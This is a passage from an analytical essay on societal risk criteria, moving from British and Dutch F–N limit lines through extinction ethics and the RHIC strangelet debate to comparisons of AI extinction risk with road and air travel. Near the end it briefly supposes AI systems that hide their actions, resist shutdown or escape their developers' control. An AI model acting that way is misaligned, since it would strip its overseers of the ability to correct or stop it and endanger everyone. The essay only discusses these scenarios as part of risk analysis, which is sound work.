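An operator can also meet the criterion by dividing a site among several companies. Suppose a chemical works has ten storage units, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people. Together they have a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, five times what the British criterion allows. If the owner transfers each unit to a separate company, every company has half the permitted frequency and passes, although the neighbours are in as much danger as before. The criterion applies to everything one company controls at a site, so it stops a company from assessing each unit separately, but not from creating new companies.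 Unlike the "salami slicing" of housing developments, this works even at a slope of 1, because each new company receives a full allowance.

*Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Jongejan, Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996) had already raised the possibility that a company might split its works. Dutch rules used to discourage this because the limit on individual risk also protected people at neighbouring plants. The split would have created plants too close to each other, and one would almost certainly have had to shut down. A 2004 decree removed this protection.

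Transport routes have no natural unit. The Dutch line for dangerous goods was 0.01/N² per kilometre per year. Jongejan compares two routes of 25 kilometres. On the first, every kilometre just meets the limit. On the second, one kilometre exceeds it by a factor of five and the other 24 have very little risk. If the regulator looks at each kilometre, the first route passes and the second fails. But the first route as a whole has 25 times the risk allowed for one kilometre, while the second has only slightly more than five times. For the country, the second route is much safer. People beside its dangerous kilometre may still object, but the limit on individual risk protects them better.

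For floods, the choice of unit also affects how many deaths count as one accident. Jonkman and colleagues mention cities, provinces, dike rings, water systems and the whole country as possible units. Policymakers were then considering dike rings, partly because most safety measures affect only one ring. But one storm can flood several rings. If it floods two and kills N people in each, a weight of N² gives a total of 2N² when the regulator assesses the rings separately and 4N² when it assesses them together. A water system is the better unit in such cases.

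Regulators can control the national total by dividing a national limit among the sites, as Vrijling and colleagues proposed. Limit lines suit this purpose better than the counterexample suggests. If every site stays below its share of the national line, the country stays below the whole line, provided that accidents at different sites don't coincide. The inconsistency means only that some sites may exceed their share even though the national total is acceptable.

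Dividing the limit equally makes sense only if the sites are similar. Jongejan would ideally give larger shares to sites where reducing the risk costs more, but because such costs are hard to estimate, he suggests a rough substitute. Each site's share is proportional to its quantity of dangerous material, with each substance measured against its threshold in the European Union's Seveso directive. In an invented network of six roads, the busiest carries 36% of the total, so it receives 0.54/N² of a national limit of 1.5/N². Jongejan concedes that the method lacks scientific rigour. Its main weakness is that the shares were meant to reflect the cost of making a road safer, and the quantity of cargo is a poor guide to that cost.

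### When a limit line is still useful

Dutch engineers accept much of the theoretical criticism. Jonkman and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to derive limit lines from expected utility theory, but they say the lines have proved useful in practice. Jongejan, one of those colleagues, also thinks the lines can be used to roughly balance the risk of large accidents against other interests. A full cost-benefit analysis takes time and money, and the effects of a disaster on society are hard to value.

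This is a good argument against requiring a full cost-benefit analysis for every site, but a weak one against a weighted total. Anyone who has calculated an F–N curve already has the frequencies and death tolls needed for the total, so a regulator could easily check both the limit line and the total. The line has the advantage of showing which accident sizes cause the problem.

The practical defence is strongest when the line only helps a regulator decide which sites need a closer look, because a misleading result then leads mainly to extra analysis. The Dutch guide value was close to this, since authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons. In Flanders, by contrast, no part of a site's curve may cross the line and there is no ALARP duty to reduce the risk further, so a misleading result matters much more.

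The defence also works better when the sites are alike. If their curves have similar shapes, they come closest to the line at about the same death toll, and ranking them by v gives nearly the same order as ranking them by a weighted total. The Dutch first drew their line for filling stations, which were fairly uniform, but the government later applied it to refineries and other sites that were less alike. A former senior official told Jongejan that politicians had thought it politically impossible to adopt a more lenient limit than the one for filling stations.

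A limit line is a poor guide to choosing between safety measures, even at a single site. At the invented chemical site, preventing the fires would save twice as many lives on average as preventing the gas release, but judged by v, preventing them would appear to achieve nothing. As Bedford points out, comparing such options requires a way to rank whole F–N curves.

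## Why extinction is not just a larger number of deaths

Regulators wrote the limits described in the earlier sections for hazards such as chemical works and filling stations, where even a very bad accident kills hundreds or thousands of people. An extinction-level risk is the risk of an event that kills everyone or leaves too few people for humanity to recover. The formulas still give a limit for such an event if we set N at 8 billion.

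### Extending the limits to everyone

At 8 billion deaths, the British and Dutch criteria allow very different yearly chances that everyone dies:

| Criterion | Yearly chance allowed | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British limit on individual risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Dutch limit on location-based risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British line, 0.01/N | About 1 in 10¹² | 0.01 |
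| Dutch guide value, 0.001/N² | About 1.6 in 10²³ | About 1 in 8 trillion |

The British individual limit would allow a chance of about 1% per century that nobody survives. The Dutch guide value would allow extinction once in 64 billion trillion years, which is more than 4 trillion times the age of the universe. The British line is 100 times as lenient as the Dutch one at ten deaths, and 80 billion times as lenient at 8 billion deaths.

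Nobody chose these figures. The British line is based on a single point, at 50 deaths, and extending it to 8 billion assumes that the same slope holds for a death toll 160 million times larger. The result depends heavily on that slope. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 makes the limit 1.35 times stricter at 1,000 deaths but 6.6 times stricter at 8 billion, where a slope of 2 makes it 160 million times stricter. We can't infer the right slope from the ministers' judgement about Canvey Island, so the extended criteria give no grounds for either permitting or forbidding a risk of extinction.

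Writing about extreme outcomes in general, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, said that society regards some risks as unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this would forbid any activity with the slightest chance of causing extinction, and nobody can prove that the chance is exactly zero.

The lines also barely distinguish extinction from near-extinction. The British line allows an event that kills 99% of humanity to be only 1% more frequent than one that kills everyone, and the Dutch guide value allows it to be 2% more frequent. If extinction is worse by much more than that, the reason must be something other than the number of deaths.

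### Nobody left to recover or learn

After an ordinary disaster, the survivors can rebuild, compensate the victims' families and change the rules. After the Enschede explosion, for example, the Dutch government listed its outstanding safety problems. Such lessons limit the total harm from a poorly understood hazard, because they often prevent later accidents. With extinction, no one survives to learn from the first accident, so a policy of correcting mistakes as they happen cannot work.

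This is a strong reason to act in advance, but it concerns how to manage the risk, not how bad the outcome would be. It also isn't unique to extinction, since the Reactor Safety Study had no record of serious accidents at American commercial reactors to draw on. People can also learn from near misses.

The absence of survivors even weakens some arguments for scale aversion. Grief, political upheaval and overloaded hospitals harm people who are still alive. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, the remaining 80 million people would suffer all of these, whereas nobody would if it killed everyone at once. In Schelling's example of the family that must fly, the absence of grieving survivors counted in favour of taking the same plane. Anyone who thinks that extinction is still much worse than the death of 99% of humanity must have some other loss in mind.

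### No record to count from

Human extinction has never happened, and it would leave nobody to record it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the evidence on events that could cause it. The probabilities of these events are hard to estimate because some are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some would involve several causes acting together.

The long survival of our ancestors is some evidence that natural hazards are unlikely to cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used how long the genus *Homo* has survived to put the chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites Seth Baum, who cautions that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans did not, so a natural disaster might now do damage in new ways.

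New technologies have no such record. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6 and attributed most of that risk to AI. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, so the term covers both extinction and a permanent collapse that some people survive. Ord meant the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is reasonable to regard it as partly guesswork.

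The lack of a record separates extinction from other rare hazards only in degree. Dutch engineers also had too few floods to build an F–N curve, so they used models. Further experience can do unusually little to improve estimates of extinction risk, because humanity would probably survive the next century whether the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. This makes any estimate less reliable, but it doesn't make extinction itself worse.

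### The loss of future generations

The best-known argument that extinction is different in kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the reverse. The survivors of the 99% war could eventually rebuild, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of human history.

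*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length, over a million times the present population. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a write-up from the podcast Hear This Idea, draws the implication that nearly all the severity of a global catastrophe lies in its effects on the long-term future.

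The argument assumes that it is a loss if people who could have lived never do. Many philosophers reject this. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that, other things being equal, a world in which someone has a third child is exactly as good as one in which they don't. If that is right, the missing generations are no loss, and extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist whether or not it happens. In Parfit's example, the 99% war would then be worse than peace by 7.92 billion deaths, and the 100% war would be worse than the 99% war by only another 80 million.

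Roberts's view fits how most people think about having children, since few believe that a couple who stop at two have made the world worse. But almost everyone agrees that creating a person whose whole life was agony would make the world worse, and it is then unclear why creating a person with a good life would not make it better. One answer is that the person in agony would exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy person who never exists has none. Yet a happy person who did exist would likewise have something to be glad of, and defenders of the view have to explain why that doesn't count.

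Roberts was replying to Jeff McMahan, who finds it intuitive that extinction would be the worst thing that could practically happen. Decades earlier, McMahan (1986) had objected to judging nuclear deterrence only by whether Americans would be "better red than dead", partly because this ignored a nuclear war's effects on future generations. Those effects include harm to people who will be born whatever happens, which someone who rejects Parfit's argument can still count.

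Other reasons to fear extinction don't depend on the value of extra lives. Ord, for example, argues that extinction would end everything that earlier generations built and passed on. This would make losing the last 1% of people especially bad, but it gives no obvious way to measure how much worse.

ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports political objections. Critics fear that attention to hypothetical future lives will distract from harm to people today, particularly marginalised and indigenous peoples, and that such high stakes could be used to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. These are good reasons to use the argument cautiously, but they do not show that it is wrong.

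### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction about what most people believe. They asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

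Each person saw one of five versions of the question. The researchers then repeated the study with 855 Americans, and tested two of the versions on 196 Oxford students and 71 people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
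| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues attribute this answer partly to sympathy for the victims, which draws attention to the immediate deaths. That would explain the higher figures for zebras and sterilisation, although the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample. They also conclude that people tend to overlook the long-term future unless someone mentions it.

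The last two versions are weaker evidence about what people would believe after careful thought. The reminder mentions only a consideration that favours one answer. The final version states that the future would be better than today "in every conceivable way" and that humanity would certainly recover from the smaller catastrophe. Responses to this version show that people care about the future if they accept those premises, but not that they accept them.

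People would also have to put a lot of extra weight on extinction to judge the second step greater in the main question. Suppose 8 billion deaths count as 100 units of badness, leaving aside any loss of the future. The first step is then worth 80 units, and the second is worth 20 plus whatever extra loss extinction involves, so the second is greater only if that extra loss exceeds 60 units. Someone who thought losing the future was half as bad as 8 billion deaths would give the same answer as someone who thought it didn't matter at all. The low figures are therefore compatible with a good deal of extra weight on extinction, though not with the million-fold weight that Bostrom's estimate implies.

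Most people surveyed think human extinction would be bad. In an earlier part of the 2019 research, 78% of Americans said so. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found 66% and 69% in two American samples and 70% in a Chinese one. But when Americans ranked eight issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of improving transport and reducing car crashes.

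Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In another experiment, some participants first considered a risk that everyone in a city of one million would die. Their median answer about extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the rest, but they did not prioritize extinction over other issues significantly more than the rest did. People's stated priorities thus respond only weakly to the size of the stakes, much as in the studies of psychic numbing.

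### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, scientists had to decide whether a small chance of destroying the Earth was acceptable. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at very high energies. As *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the ordinary matter it touched into strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

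Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused collisions like the collider's for billions of years. The simplest argument, that the Moon has survived them, is not enough, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break apart, whereas one from the collider might be slow enough to survive. They therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and the affected stars would eventually explode like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

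The physicists calculated that a single collision has at most a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year for ten years, the chance of catastrophe is at most 2 in 100 million. They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this last claim does not follow. At the upper bound, one dangerous strangelet would be expected in 500 million years, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. More importantly, Kent multiplied the ten-year bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. A government would surely not have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. If a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain,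 the bound alone cannot show that the experiment is acceptable.

Under the bound, any one person's risk of death rises by at most 2 in a billion a year, which is 500 times below the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. Kent notes that the bound over ten years is comparable to an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in one year. De Rújula reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. That would be a fair objection to a prediction of 120 deaths, because the probability is an upper bound and the true risk may be zero. But Kent was asking whether the bound was low enough to be reassuring by itself, and the size of the population clearly matters to that question.

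In their safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues also argued that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. The first version described bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such reassurances and recalculated the bounds. The weakest new bound, 1 in 100,000, still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent objected to presenting the bounds as sufficient without the theoretical argument, but did not dispute that argument, and the collider may well have been perfectly safe.

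Kent then asked what bound would be low enough. British policy on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million a year. Kent took this as a limit on accidents that kill about five people and scaled it to an accident that would kill everyone in the world, which gave a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Including 10¹⁷ future lives lowered the limit to 1 in 10²².

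This step is much less convincing than the figure of 120 expected deaths. The waste policy limits the risk to individuals, and Kent says that the exposed group can range from a few people to a few hundred. If we start from 500 people instead of five, the answer becomes 1 in 10¹³. The policy protects whoever is alive, now or in the future, from radiation, but it does not count fewer births as a harm. Kent acknowledges that the value of future lives is controversial and that public policy should follow the majority's view, which nobody knew at the time.

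Some officials preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. Kent put the annual chance of extinction by a large asteroid between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The test used the lower figure, which is about half the bound for the collider. But a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Kent observed that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes.

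There is also a limit to how small a risk anyone can demonstrate. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one in a million chance of error "far from negligible" when the outcome is a global catastrophe. Suppose a safety argument has a one in a million chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in a billion, however small the risk calculated in the argument. Showing that the total risk is below 1 in 10¹⁵ would require confidence that few arguments could ever justify.

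### What present lives alone justify

Kent's calculation of 120 deaths counts every present life equally and gives no value to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same principle to government spending. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people.

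"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" estimates that a set of American programmes against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It assumes the programmes would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost of the programmes.

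This calculation includes no scale aversion, so a death in a nuclear war counts the same as a death on the road. It also ignores everyone outside the United States, and several other assumptions are also cautious. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which rests on Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. On their cautious values, the programmes break even at about 0.06 points, so if the reduction were half as large, the costs would exceed the benefits. Whether the assumed reduction is plausible also depends on the size of the risk. Based mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the chance of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade, so the programmes would have to remove about a twentieth of it. If the true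 chance were ten times lower, they would have to remove more than half. The case avoids the dispute about future generations, but there is still no record from which to estimate the risk.

They also argue that Parfit's and Bostrom's reasoning is too demanding to guide a democratic government. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. This is a good objection to giving future generations overwhelming weight, but a government could still give them some weight without accepting every sacrifice that Bostrom's figure would justify.

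Giving even moderate weight to humanity's survival would change some decisions. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a higher priority for someone who counts present lives than for someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival. Refuges are a higher priority for the second person. A well-stocked shelter might save only a few thousand people in a global catastrophe, which would rarely justify its cost, but those people could be the ones who rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want to protect the distant future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, that would provide $1.65 billion.

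## What goes wrong when AI extinction risk is compared with traffic risk

In the best-documented comparison of extinction with traffic, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) used a figure of 0.1% a year for the chance of human extinction. They wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* that, if that figure was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The dangers they considered included nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

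Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals the yearly chance that it happens, here 1 in 1,000. *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, the Atlantic article that spread the claim, put Americans' yearly risk of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395. At that rate, an American would be more than nine times as likely to die from extinction as in a crash. The lower factor of five probably reflects the worldwide risk of dying in a crash, which was then about 1 in 6,000 a year.

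### How an assumption became an estimate

The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, which used it for a different purpose, to discount future benefits. Economists usually give benefits in the distant future less weight than benefits today, partly because people are impatient. The Stern Review rejected impatience as a reason to neglect later generations, but kept a small discount in case those generations never exist. With an assumed 0.1% chance of extinction a year, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 90% of its weight. At a more usual discount rate of 3% a year, it would keep about 5%.

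An extinction risk of 0.1% a year would be a strange forecast, because if it stayed at that level for 10,000 years, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving that long.

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman traces how the meaning of a 0.1% annual extinction risk changed as it was repeated. The main text of the 2016 report said the Stern Review "suggested" this figure. A full-page quotation in the same report repeated it but added "if this estimate is correct". The Atlantic then built its article around the comparison and dropped that condition. Geier's *Fortune* article, *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (2016), presented the 0.1% as the Stern Review's belief. It also converted a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a crash to 1.2%, when it is 0.83%.

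Cook (2016) reports in *The end is nigh!* that the researchers had to qualify their most startling statistic within days, after a mathematician criticised it online. They conceded that the number was a modelling assumption, linked to the critique and got The Atlantic to change its text. The magazine's correction notice contained a new mistake, giving the chance as .01 instead of .001.

Sandman describes a similar case from 2004. An economist at the American Centers for Disease Control ran assumptions about a flu pandemic through a computer model, which gave a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The media reported this as the agency's prediction. In both cases the number came from a respected institution, and few readers would have checked what it was for.

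The 2016 report's broader argument still holds after the correction, because it doesn't depend on the factor of five. The argument is that people take precautions against car crashes even though each person's risk is low, so a low probability is no reason to ignore extinction.

A later comparison has similar faults. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh wrote a 2021 book on catastrophic risks, *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* In an article of the same name about the book, he starts from a one in six chance that humanity is wiped out within a century. He writes that this makes the typical Australian fifteen times as likely to die in such a catastrophe as in a car crash. The publisher's description of the book gives the same factor for a typical American and names out-of-control AI as one of the dangers. The factor can't be right for both countries, because people die on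 American roads at more than twice the Australian rate. The one in six also matches Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that many people survive, yet the description gives it as the chance that an American will die.

### Aeroplanes and AI

Comparisons that single out AI often use aeroplanes. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times opinion article, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would still board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) used a similar image, in which Boeing's head of safety gives a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

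The aeroplane is a better comparison than the car in one respect, because a crash can kill everyone on board at once. But people can avoid that risk by not flying, and aircraft engineers can draw on test flights and the record of earlier planes. AI researchers have no such record for systems that nobody has built yet.

The survey behind the analogy is also weaker evidence than its description suggests. Harari and colleagues describe over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, half of whom gave a chance of 10% or more. The survey had 738 participants, recruited through two academic conferences, and only about 160 of them answered that question. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites a different question from the same survey, on which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. That question mentioned extinction only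 as an example.

A comparison with aeroplanes can also make AI risk seem less urgent. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked the urgency of controlling AI much smarter than people, comparing it to worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Airliners became very safe, but only after decades of crashes, investigations and redesign. An AI disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to investigate it or redesign the system.

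LeCun's analogy also depends on there being plenty of time. The first jet airliner entered service 27 years after 1925. In January 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI within three years at 50%, according to *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of statements by the campaign group ControlAI.

The choice of vehicle in a comparison affects how an audience reacts, whatever the size of the risk. Sandman notes that driving is deadlier than flying, but people fear plane crashes far more because they are rarer, more memorable and kill many people at once. A speaker who wants to alarm people therefore has a reason to compare AI risk with a plane crash rather than a car crash.

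### What experts estimate

People in the field call their estimate of the chance of an AI disaster "p(doom)". The term has no fixed definition. "Doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of control, within ten years or at any time.

The largest survey on the subject (Grace and colleagues, 2025) covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It included three differently worded questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, summarises the results.

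One reason for caution is that a small change in wording seems to have doubled the researchers' typical answer. The median was 5% when the question was about AI causing such an outcome in any way, but 10% when it was about such an outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different researchers answered the two questions.

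Forecasters with a good record on other subjects have given much lower figures. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which such "superforecasters" and specialists exchanged arguments for months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The discussions did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

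Individual estimates vary even more. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at about 10%. The Australian Treasury's lecture cites estimates collected by the economists Growiec and Prettner, which range from zero to well above 10%. When asked in 2011 how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI, Legg replied, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

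Some warnings about AI do not include a number. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. If that happens, he wrote, "most people could die".

### From an estimate to a yearly risk

To compare these estimates with traffic, we have to turn them into individual risk per year. If the chance of extinction over T years is P, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk r is

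r = −ln(1 − P)/T

For small values of P, this is close to P/T. The table compares the results with the latest road figures, 1 in 43,000 a year for Britain and 1 in 9,300 for the United States:

| Estimate | Average yearly risk | Compared with British roads | Compared with American roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 times | Half |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 17 times | 4 times |
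| AI researchers in the survey, 5% in 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | 22 times | 5 times |
| Ord, 10% in 100 years | 1 in 950 | 45 times | 10 times |

All these estimates are higher than the risk on British roads, so anyone who accepts one of them has a selfish reason to care about AI safety. But the ratios between the two risks are much less informative than they look.

The average yearly risk depends on the period an estimate covers. If the survey's 5% applied to the next 20 years instead of the next 100, the risk would be 1 in 390 a year. Many estimates of p(doom) don't specify a period, so they can't be converted to a yearly risk.

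The risk of extinction from AI is also unlikely to be the same every year. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. If that is right, this year's risk is close to zero, and the danger lies in years when such systems exist. Last year's road deaths are a good forecast of this year's, but the average extinction risk over a century is a poor estimate of the risk in any particular year.

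A person's lifetime risk also depends on their age, because older people have fewer years left in which a catastrophe could kill them. At a constant annual risk of 1 in 1,950, someone with 80 years left to live has a 4% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and someone with 20 years left has a 1% chance.

Finally, extinction and individual death are different outcomes. The survey and Ord's estimate both include a permanent loss of control that many people might survive, so the last two rows may overstate the risk of death from such an event. The figures also leave out disasters in which AI kills many people but not everyone, even though an event that kills 90% of humanity is nearly as dangerous for one person as an event that kills everybody.

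### Are the estimates good enough to compare?

The British road figure is a count of 1,538 deaths, while the AI figures are people's beliefs, which some critics think are too poorly founded for any comparison.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from the record of similar events, as insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as physicists do for asteroid impacts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that neither method works for extinction by AI, because no past event is similar enough and no theory describes how it would happen. That leaves personal judgement. A long record of correct forecasts is a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, but a good record on elections or wars is little evidence of skill with very rare events.

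The Australian Treasury's lecture gives the yearly chance of a house fire as about 1 in 300. An insurer with 300,000 houses can expect about 1,000 fires a year, usually within about 30 of that number, and would soon notice if the estimate was wrong. No one can check an estimate of extinction risk this way. Suppose we give equal credence to two forecasters, one of whom puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% and the other at 10%. If humanity survives the century, our confidence in the first forecaster should rise only from 50% to 52%.

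People who give a probability of AI catastrophe may not intend it as a measurement. Axios reports that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If someone says "10%" to mean that they can't rule out a disaster, dividing it by 100 years to get an annual risk and comparing the result with road deaths treats the number as more precise than the speaker meant it to be.

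These are good objections to saying that AI is 22 times as dangerous as British roads, but they apply equally to saying that it is less dangerous. We can use the comparison without relying on anyone's estimate by asking how likely extinction would have to be to match the risk from traffic. Over 50 years, the average person in Britain has about a 1 in 860 chance of dying on the roads, and the average American about 1 in 190. To think that AI is the smaller danger, someone in Britain has to be confident that the chance of extinction by AI within 50 years is below 1 in 860. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calculate that chance, then people have little basis for being sure that it is so low.

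### Cars that share a driver

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is much sounder. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This compares two rates for the same kind of event, and injury crashes are common enough to give a clear result over that distance.

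The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. American roads overall average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, and perhaps fewer on city streets. A difference between three deaths and one could easily be chance.

It is even weaker evidence about the risk that many cars fail together. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Nobody takes drivers in other states off the road when one human driver misreads a closure, but Waymo's cars share software, so a fault that shows up in a few of them may be present in all.

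Bernard and colleagues saw this danger in shared navigation software. Suppose a faulty update had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 500 people in a single day. That risk would add 0.5 expected deaths a year, but ten years of crash statistics would have a 99% chance of containing no sign of it. Driverless cars could therefore have an excellent safety record and still carry a small risk of a disaster that human drivers could never cause.

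Shared software also has an advantage, because the company can stop the whole fleet and correct every car. That works as long as the cars respond to commands and the first failures are small. People who fear extinction by AI worry about systems that resist shutdown and a first failure too large to recover from.

### Who takes the risk and who gains

Most people who could die on the roads also benefit from them, because they use them to get to work, see friends and receive deliveries. They can also make themselves safer than average by wearing a seat belt, driving sober or taking the train, whereas extinction would kill everyone, however careful they had been. Sandman observes that any driver can list such precautions, but few people can name anything they could do themselves about a takeover by AI.

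The people who decide whether to build a dangerous AI share its risk with everyone else but may gain far more from it. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an opinion article in *New Scientist*, suggests that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control. If an escape killed everyone, that 1% chance would amount to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as roads cause worldwide in 70 years.

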